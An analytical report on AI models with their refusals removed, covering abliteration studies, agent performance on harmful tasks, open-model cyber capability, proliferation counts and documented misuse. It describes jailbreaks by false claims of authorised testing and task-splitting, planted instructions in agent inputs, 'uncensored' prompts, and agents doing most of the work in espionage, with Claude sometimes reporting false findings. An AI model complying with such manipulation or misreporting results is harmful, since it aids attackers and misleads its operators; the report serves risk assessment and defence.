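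*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests both how completely refusals are removed and how much ability is lost. It runs each version of a model on security tasks, tests of general ability and requests outside the permitted work, and checks some of the results by running them in a sandbox. According to Young, the paper found that removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

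A gap like this makes sense if the unedited model already attempted most of the security tasks, because removing refusals can improve the score only on tasks that the model used to decline and is able to do. For a security professional doing legitimate work, the extra 0.04 may not justify using a model that also accepts far more unsafe requests. David and Gervais include a simpler alternative in their design, which is to leave the weights alone and explain in the prompt that the work is authorised.

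Neither study shows that refusal-removed models are harmless. Removing refusals makes the most difference to a large model that can do a dangerous task but refuses, and almost none to a small model that already complies. A compliance rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

Researchers can also measure competence without using dangerous subjects. They train a model to refuse a harmless topic, get past the refusal, and check the answers against a known solution. Young cites a study of this kind in which jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. The models in that study still had their refusals in place, so the figure doesn't apply to edited weights, but it shows how misleading it can be to count every answer as a success.

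### Side effects beyond harmful requests

The most consistent side effect is a drop in mistaken refusals, which many users want. In Young's tests on 350 harmless prompts, these refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the failed edit of Gemma 4.

Young cites a study by Fafuła in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that the original models had never refused. Someone who uses such a model to assess a business plan could get worse advice without seeing any sign of the edit. Ko found that abliteration also did not remove a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script in use.

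An agent also has to produce tool calls in exactly the right format, and it should ignore instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or email. None of Young's five tests covers either ability. IFEval comes closest to testing tool calls, because it also requires the model to follow precise instructions. The corrected edit of Gemma 4 lost 10.4 points on it. But a model can do well on IFEval and still choose the wrong tool or misread the result.

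Instructions planted in material that an agent reads can endanger its operator. If a web page contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, a model that has kept its refusals might decline because the request looks harmful. An edited model might still recognise the harm, since removal can leave that ability intact, but send the files anyway. However, training to rank instructions by their source might survive the edit. The tests described here can't show which effect is stronger, because they give the model harmful requests directly and never hide them in material it reads during another task.

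## How competent have agents built on these models been?

Researchers have rarely removed a model's refusals, given it tools and measured how well it carries out harmful work. Lermen and colleagues did so in 2024, and their edited Llama models completed 26 of 28 harmful tasks. But the tasks were easy, and the models are now old. For current models, the best available guide is the performance of the unmodified versions, which government institutes have tested in much more detail.

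### An early direct test

The 28 tasks ranged from writing an insulting email to paying an assassin. To steal a password, for example, the agent had to look through a folder of invented personal files, open the right one and report what it found. Lermen and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after removing the refusal direction. They also set 24 harmless tasks, such as checking facts about current events, to see whether the edit damaged the agent.

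| Model | Harmful tasks completed (of 28) | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, unmodified | 18 | 7 | 21 |
| 70B, edited | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| 8B, unmodified | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| 8B, edited | 26 | 0 | 19 |

After the edit, the 70B model no longer refused anything. It completed eight more harmful tasks than before and two fewer harmless ones, though the drop in harmless tasks was not statistically significant.

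The paper contradicts itself about how often the unmodified 8B model refused. Its results table lists three refusals, but a chart caption says the model refused most of the harmful tasks, which can't be true if it completed 18 and failed ten. This doesn't affect the edited model's score. But if the table is correct, refusals explain only three of the ten failures, and the paper doesn't explain why the edit fixed eight.

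The scoring was also generous. For some tasks, the researchers checked the result directly, such as whether the right wallet had received the money. For others, they relied only on the agent's own report of success, so an agent that wrote a weak blackmail email and reported success would pass. The researchers describe this reliance on self-reports as an area for improvement.

The 8B and 70B models both completed 26 of 28 tasks, which is the clearest sign that the tasks were too easy. A model with nearly nine times as many parameters should do better at difficult work, so the test can't show the limits of either model's ability. Lermen and colleagues also call for much more complex tasks.

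Every run also used a system prompt telling the model that it had no rules to follow. The chat requests, all of which the unmodified models had refused, came with the same prompt, so the comparison between chat and agent is fair. With an ordinary prompt, though, an unmodified model might have refused more often as an agent.

### Two larger studies

*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, is a larger test of the same kind. Agents use simulated tools to attempt 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. To score well, an agent has to complete the steps of a task, not just agree to help. *AgentHarm* found that leading models carried out many of the tasks without any jailbreak. A simple, reusable jailbreak prompt made them comply more often, and they could still work coherently through several steps.

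That result suggests that an agent can stop refusing requests and still be competent. But it is only indirect evidence about edited models, because the researchers used prompts to get past refusals and didn't change the weights.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. The company acted as a well-resourced attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. It trained one version on biology tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges in which the model could write and run code. OpenAI was trying to make the model more skilled as well as willing, whereas abliteration only removes refusals.

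The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss added little in biology. The study is a stronger test of the worst case than any by Lermen and colleagues, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and both gpt-oss and o3 date from 2025.

There is little direct evidence beyond these studies. In David and Gervais's security tests, described in the previous section, removing refusals barely raised the score on the work itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading open model in July 2026 but chose not to test any version with its refusals removed. Nobody has yet published a test comparing the original and edited versions of a current, server-sized open model on long, harmful agent tasks.

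### The unmodified model as a guide

A careful edit adds no ability and usually removes little, so an edited model should do about as well as the original on any task the original doesn't refuse.

If the original model refused part of a test, its score understates what an edited copy could do. An attacker can also improve the copy by training it for a particular kind of work, as OpenAI did, or by building a better program around it. But the original's score can also overstate the copy's ability, because a careless edit can seriously damage the model. Nobody has measured how edits affect long agent tasks.

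Refusals have little effect on measurements of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models from Chinese companies. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests, and when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

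### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI uses two kinds of test to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in capability. It finds the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counts the months between their releases.

The first has 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need an expert with ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

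The other kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. One range imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not a leading cyber model even when it was new.

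GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the cyber range, then made no further progress. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer ranges. The ranges also lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected network, so a model's progress on them overstates what it could do against such a network.

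Together, these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if every attempt stalls at the same step.

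CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly judged the model's cyber ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability to be close to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. The gap depends heavily on the type of work, as the scores below (in percent) show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
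| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 matches the closed models on science questions. On the other three tests, where the model has to act, check the result and continue, its scores are between about a third and four-fifths of theirs. A comparison based on exam questions would therefore overstate a local agent's ability.

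PortBench is useful because CAISI has never published it, so developers can't have trained their models on it. Z.ai places the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious framing. Removing its refusals would help an attacker very little with tasks like these. Lermen and colleagues found the same pattern of refusals two years earlier.

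### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues had said that the lag was less than a year and shrinking.

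The lag in hacking may be longer. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so the estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

There is reason to expect the gap between open and closed models to widen somewhat, though. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded, and it warned that its July estimate couldn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an early test of a Chinese model released in July, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models, which suggests that it had not.

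Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that CAISI and Epoch both test models in a very simple agent program, with a command line and a fixed token budget. Developers train their models in fuller programs such as Claude Code, so the simple version may not show what a model can do in practice. The objection applies to both open and closed models, and it is unclear which a fuller program would help more.

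A model that lags the best ones by several months may still be capable enough to be dangerous. In an October 2026 test listed on Epoch's page, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. An attacker only needs a model that can do this before the update arrives.

### What fits on a laptop, a workstation and a server

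The lag figures describe the best open models, which are too large for most people's computers. The memory that a model's weights need is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB of memory and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with 744 billion parameters needs about 372 GB, which would fill more than four data-centre processors with 80 GB each. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors in the cloud at 8 bits per weight, which takes twice as much memory.

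*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested models of very different sizes on the same agent tasks. The agent handles customer service for a bank. It talks to a simulated customer, consults the bank's rules and changes accounts, averaging about ten tool calls per task. It passes only if the bank's database ends up exactly right. None of the models had their refusals removed, but the tasks are harmless and give them little reason to refuse.

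The table shows the results when Lim and colleagues put the necessary documents directly into the prompt. They ran the three smallest models on their own hardware and the other two through online services. Epoch lists Qwen3.5-Flash as the hosted form of a 35-billion-parameter open model, so it represents here what a workstation can run.

| Hardware | Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Tasks passed |
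|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | LFM-2.5 | 8.5 billion | 4.3 GB | 6 of 95 (6.3%) |
| Laptop | Granite-4.1 | 8.8 billion | 4.4 GB | 2 of 51 (3.9%) |
| Laptop | Gemma-4 | 11.9 billion | 6.0 GB | 6 of 92 (6.5%) |
| Workstation | Qwen3.5-Flash | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 20 of 96 (20.8%) |
| Server | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | – | – | 43 of 93 (46.2%) |

The differences between hardware tiers are large, but the figures are imprecise because each model attempted each task only once, in a single subject area. Granite-4.1 returned empty replies so often that only 51 of its runs could be counted. The tasks are also hard for all the models. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's pass rate fell to 21.1% and Qwen's to 7.3% when they had to search for the documents themselves.

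The workstation looks much better on general benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, the Qwen model scores 144.9, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models in spring 2026, and 158.2 for GPT-5.5. Qwen's score is between those of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, two of the leading closed models of spring 2025. This fits Epoch's earlier finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor match the performance of frontier models within a year.

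Larger models are not always better. The bigger gpt-oss model, with about 117 billion parameters, scores 140.8 on the same index, below the much smaller but newer Qwen model. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but the comparison shows how quickly newer models can improve the agent that a given computer can run.

Poor setup can also make a local agent perform much worse than its model is capable of. Lim and colleagues had to discard their first results for the small models because the local runner, Ollama, was cutting off roughly two-thirds of every prompt without reporting an error. The lost text included the bank's rules and the tool descriptions, and the models passed at most 1% of the tasks. Someone who builds an agent at home could make the same mistake and see only that the agent performs badly.

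### Why small models fail at long tasks

A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing n independent steps is pⁿ. Over a single step, an agent that is right 98% of the time would be almost impossible to tell from one that is right 99.5% of the time, but over 50 steps the first has about a 36% chance of success (0.98⁵⁰) and the second about 78%.

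The steps in a real task are not independent. In the bank test, about 72% of DeepSeek-v4-Pro's changes to accounts had exactly the right details, and a typical task required eight correct changes. If mistakes were spread at random, the model would get all eight right only about 7% of the time. It passed 46% of the tasks, probably because its mistakes were concentrated in the harder tasks and it could sometimes correct them. The simple formula therefore underestimates how often an agent succeeds when it can notice and correct its errors.

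The small models didn't recover. Lim and colleagues stopped every run after 60 steps. Gemma-4 reached that limit in 82 of its 92 runs, and in all 82 it had made an identical tool call at least five times. In one run, it looked up the same customer by name 27 times and did nothing else. DeepSeek-v4-Pro and the other larger models almost never reached the limit.

Because of these loops, the small models seldom got far enough to make a serious mistake. They averaged about half an account change per task, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro averaged more than five. Gemma-4 looked something up 78 times for every change it made. LFM-2.5 also called tools that didn't exist.

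Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a call right after being told it failed. The tendency changed steadily with model size, but all the models studied were small enough to run on a machine with 17 GB of memory, so the results don't show at what size the problem goes away.

In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a study of small models in cyberattacks, the agent could suggest a plausible next step but couldn't maintain a multi-stage plan. It mistook error messages for progress and invented commands. When a separate control program detected that the agent was repeating itself and told it that the approach had failed, the model often issued the same command in slightly different words. The researchers concluded that the model's reasoning was the bottleneck and that such an agent can't work unattended for long.

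Larger models can get stuck too. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash, a closed Google model, repeated an identical tool call at least once in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering tests. This is a much milder problem than Gemma-4's, since even a single repeat counts. The agent's design was partly responsible. When the model planned all its calls in advance, the rate fell to 1.9% on one test and 5.9% on the other. A better program around the model can therefore prevent some loops, although it may help less if the model can't plan well.

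These failures matter less when the work is short or a person is supervising. Writing a threatening email takes one or two steps, far fewer than a long attack on a company's network. An operator who sees an agent repeat itself can stop it and suggest something else. Most of Lermen and colleagues' 28 tasks from 2024 needed only a few tool calls, which probably explains how an edited model with 8 billion parameters completed 26 of them, while newer models of similar size passed almost none of the bank's tasks.

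## How widely do these models and agents circulate?

People have published thousands of refusal-removed models, and more than a thousand public software projects use or recommend them. Nobody knows how many of those projects are agents or how often people run them. Researchers at 10a Labs made the most detailed count by searching Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

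### The 10a Labs census

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and checked every upload by 15 prolific publishers. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% of them as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed (quantized) copies of already uncensored models, 547 merges, and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

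The compressed copies matter because the original file is often too big for a home computer. Different people usually publish the originals and the copies. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and only 24% of them also published copies. Most of those accounts (61%) released only one model.

Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 36% of them with a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. The second-largest has disappeared from Hugging Face since the census. The third-largest belongs to a student who describes himself as part of mradermacher's team, so there may be fewer independent operations than accounts.

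Each original model has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but a few publishers' models raise the average. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of 192 models from one publisher, huihui-ai, or more than nine per model. Without huihui-ai, the average would be about 1.9.

These are counts of repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, so one edited model can be counted several times if it appears in different formats. GPT-5 sorted each result only once, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. All eight authors worked for 10a Labs, and the paper doesn't say what the firm sells or whether it profits from concern about these models.

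About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which fit on a laptop. In the bank test from the previous section, newer models of 8 to 12 billion parameters passed fewer than 7% of the tasks. The most common refusal-removed models are therefore among the least able to work as agents without supervision.

### How Heretic raised production

Before November 2025, someone who wanted to abliterate a model had to know how to find its refusal direction and write code to remove it. The tool Heretic reduced this to a single command. In its first month, people used it to make 132 original models, more than half of that month's total. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after its release.

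The number of accounts publishing originals also rose, from about 640 to more than 1,055. About 49% of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026, and if that share held throughout the period, it accounted for about 183 models a month. The other 155 or so are still well above the earlier rate of 89. On these figures, Heretic accounts for roughly three-quarters of the rise. The real share could be higher, because the tool used isn't identified for 38% of all originals in the census, or lower, because some of Heretic's users would otherwise have made models with older tools.

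Edited versions now appear very soon after a new release. The law firm Akerman, citing the Financial Times, reports that Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Engenious reports on its company blog that an edited version of Qwen3.8-27B appeared on 15 August 2026, that a version for local runners came out the next day, and that the first edited version had 4,285 downloads by 17 August.

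### Why applications followed ease of deployment

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, default to or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic was released, so the increase in new models that followed Heretic can't have started the acceleration. 10a Labs links the acceleration to improvements in Ollama that made models much easier to add to a program. The README files of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, and 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

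The Dolphin models show the same pattern. About 30% of the applications use them, mainly because Ollama includes them in its own library, where a developer can add one with a single command. Only 109 applications use Huihui-ai's models, despite their 1,800 copies, compared with 499 for Dolphin. This makes sense because a developer needs only one model that answers the requests, so more edited versions of Qwen add little.

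The timing is weaker evidence than Dolphin's lead over huihui-ai. 10a Labs didn't compare these applications with similar ones built on ordinary models. If both kinds grew equally fast in 2025, the cause could have been a general boom in AI software. Such a boom can't explain Dolphin's lead, although Dolphin is also older and better known.

GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous, so there is no harmless group, even though many of the programs process documents. One GitHub user maintained both a hacking assistant and a malware generator, built on the same Dolphin model. 10a Labs notes that such programs are malicious because of their prompts, tools and interface. Their developers had not modified the model further.

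Lin and colleagues got a very different result in 2025. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged that most had benign purposes. They classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling. The 10a Labs search was later and broader, and used a different definition of malicious. Neither percentage measures misuse, because a program advertised for hacking may have no users, and someone can use an ordinary chatbot to write a phishing email.

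### Why the model counts differ

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, and Sokhansanj counted 8,608. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The table compares the three counts whose definitions are clearest.

| Source | Period | What counts | Models | Compressed copies among them |
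|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Safeguards deliberately removed | 12,182 | 8,164 |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | No proper safeguards, whether removed or never added | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| WXXI News | Listed in May 2026 | Abliterated | Over 6,000 | Not given |

The top two totals are close only by coincidence. Lin and colleagues' count starts nearly two years earlier than the other and ends before Heretic existed. They also searched differently, by mapping which models and datasets each model came from. Their software could classify a model as uncensored if a developer had trained it on data known to contain harmful answers, even when its description didn't mention safeguards. On models whose status was already known, this method was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. The 10a Labs search relied heavily on keywords,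 so it may have missed uncensored models that weren't labeled that way.

Lin and colleagues' definition is too broad for counting refusal-removed models. It covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models that nobody trained to refuse. The most downloaded model they count as "uncensored" is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with almost 20 million downloads. Many people download base models to train them for harmless purposes.

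The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Five base models in the top ten account for about 50 million of those downloads, or 28%. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Lin and colleagues' headline figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

The most common method has also changed. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models and 1,620 made by training. By the time of the NPR story, abliterated models outnumbered those made by other methods, according to a US government-supported counterterrorism research centre. This is consistent with the rise in production that followed Heretic.

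Security companies sometimes make larger claims with less support. Orr (2026) claims in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, a blog post for the AI security company Alice, that altered models have had "millions of downloads", but he doesn't show how he counted them. Orr is Alice's co-founder, and the post promotes the company's product for detecting dangerous AI activity. The figure may be correct, but Alice benefits if customers find it alarming. The NPR story also relies on Alice for an interview with its chief executive and for research on Heretic's popularity.

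Even an accurate download count is a poor measure of use. A server may download the same file many times, and a copy passed between two computers isn't counted. A single download might serve one hobbyist who tries the model once or everyone who uses a public chatbot. In the 10a Labs census, 110 applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, where many people can use the same copy. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other sites, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

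Heretic had 17,800 GitHub stars by April 2026, but a star works like a bookmark and doesn't show that the person who gave it ran the program.

### Servers left open to the internet

Some local models can be observed because their owners have accidentally or deliberately made them public. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can change this. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, produced with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that strangers could reach.

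The scan lasted 293 days. Many of the servers were online only briefly, and the researchers saw 36% of them just once. A core of about 23,000 servers accounted for most of the observations. Many of the servers were on home or telecom networks. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS describes these servers as "configured for action", but the scan read only the list of features each server reported. A model can support tool calls without being connected to a tool, so the figure doesn't show that nearly half of the servers were running agents.

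There is even less evidence about missing safeguards. In the scan, at least 201 servers, or about 0.1%, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety rules. These prompts don't alter the model's weights, and an unmodified model may still refuse. The 201 also exclude any server running an abliterated model with an ordinary prompt. Some prompts were hidden from the scan, so the true number of servers with "uncensored" prompts is probably higher, but even a complete count wouldn't show how many models have had their refusals removed.

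SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use open servers to write spam or phishing messages while the owners pay for the electricity. This is plausible, since many of the servers require no password, but the scan did not measure how often it happens. SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, which sells security software, and Censys sells data from its scans, so both companies have a commercial reason to draw attention to exposed machines. Their count also leaves out local models that are kept private, as Ollama's are by default.

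### A paid version with no hardware to buy

The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has. In August 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration.ai began selling access to an edited version of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Customers can use it in a web browser or connect their own software to it, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

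The company says its service is meant for security work that other models refuse, such as testing a client's defences. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that TechCrunch found the service also agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in Chrome and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. The fact that it agreed doesn't show that the code worked or that the biology was correct.

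In October 2026, the company added a cheaper model based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The company's page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* advertises that the service works with most programs written for OpenAI's interface and charges only for the text the model produces. Someone who already has an agent program may therefore be able to switch models without buying hardware or rebuilding the agent.

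Other services hosted uncensored models before Abliteration.ai. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that used them in 2025, of which 37 offered erotic role-play. The sites' most popular model had 13 billion parameters. Venice.ai was already selling access to uncensored models, one of them at $0.20 per million input tokens. Abliteration.ai added an edited version of one of the most capable open models, sold specifically for hacking and agent work.

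Unlike a locally run model, a hosted service has an operator who can filter requests, close accounts and receive a court order. Abliteration.ai uses some of this control. In the news site Gizmodo's article *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a spokesperson said the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company also offers customers an optional moderation layer.

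Other controls are weak. SC Media reports that Abliteration.ai had no robust identity checks, and the company says it keeps no record of what customers send or receive. If so, it could still block requests as they arrive, but it could not review past conversations after a crime. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues for legal obligations that cover companies like this one, which would be easier to enforce than rules about files on private computers.

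### Which of these are agents?

10a Labs sorted applications by purpose, which doesn't reveal whether they are agents. The 257 it classed as cybersecurity tools could include both chat windows that explain an attack and programs that run commands on their own. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether each program carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results to the model. This would be slow, but it is possible because the code is public.

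It would still not show how often people run the agents, since an agent that works only with local files may never connect to the internet. Hosted services such as Abliteration.ai and Venice.ai have more data, because they charge by the token and so must measure how much their customers use. But press coverage of Abliteration.ai gives no figures for customers or usage, and any such figures would combine agents with ordinary chats unless the company separated them.

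Finding out what the agents achieve is even harder, because none of these counts measures completed tasks. The same repository can produce a working agent and one that repeats the same failed command for hours, and the failing one may use more tokens. Evidence of results has to come from tests or from incidents in which investigators identified the model.

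## What have attackers and defenders chosen in practice?

The best-documented attacks by AI agents ran on hosted models with their refusals intact. The known cases involving open-weight models are smaller, and most come from decoy or monitored servers rather than from victims. The best-known defensive case involved an open-weight model that nobody appears to have modified. These choices are some evidence of what each kind of model offers its users, although local misuse is much harder to detect than hosted misuse.

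### Attacks run on hosted models

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

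Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so the group couldn't edit out the model's refusals. Instead, the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimates from the volume and timing of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

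Because the group used a hosted model, its sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

Anthropic doesn't know why the group accepted this risk, but a likely reason is that closed models were more capable. In AISI's hacking tests, open models trailed closed ones by more in 2025 than in 2026, so a group that chose an open model for privacy in 2025 would have had a noticeably weaker agent.

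Attackers kept using hosted models even as open ones improved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator, whom Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. In another case, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

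Some of the ShinyHunters attackers also stole their victims' API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a hosted model. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. The provider could still see the requests, but they came through someone else's account, so a provider can't always tell who is using its model.

Anthropic says these are the most notable cases it found rather than typical misuse. They show what some attackers achieved with hosted models, but not how often attackers succeed.

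### Attackers who used other people's servers

On 12 June 2026, someone connected an automated hacking tool to an Ollama server that accepted requests from anyone on the internet. Clark (2026) describes the incident in *LLMjacking evolved*, written for Sysdig, a security company that could see the server's traffic. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig was able to reconstruct the tool's design.

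The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama doesn't offer. Clark concludes that the operator had taken a tool that worked with paid services and pointed it at a free server. Three more were ordinary open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The seventh was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with its refusals removed, and the tool requested it only in its first probes.

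The tool also told the model at every stage that the work was an authorised security test. Clark interprets this as an attempt to keep the model cooperative. A model with its refusals removed should rarely need such persuasion, so the operator was probably not relying on one.

The tool let the model keep choosing actions until it could run commands on the target. In one version, the model could only suggest actions, and a separate program checked whether they had worked. This avoids one of the problems GTG-1002 had with Claude, false claims of success, because the model doesn't judge the results.

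There were no known victims. The targets were all on private networks. They included practice applications the operator had set up and an address range used by the training site HackTheBox. Clark calls the operator a threat actor but concedes that the tool's purpose is unclear and could be legitimate, although taking someone else's computing power would still be illegal. Clark doesn't report how often the tool broke into its practice targets.

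Zenity Labs caught three more operators on its decoy servers in spring 2026. One sent the instructions for Strix, an AI agent for penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), and aimed it at a French auction site. Zenity blocked the attempt before it finished. Another connected 150 hacking tools but gave the model no target. The third sent a persona that forbade ethical warnings, followed only by test messages such as "hello".

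Zenity's account doesn't mention a refusal-removed model in any of the three cases. The Strix instructions and the persona both claimed full authorisation, much as GTG-1002 had. The operator with the 150 tools first checked which models the server had, and seems to have been willing to use any of them. The clearest benefit for all these operators was free computing power without an account in their name.

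### What visitors asked a decoy server for

Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Nearly 80% of the requests were only for information about the server or its models.

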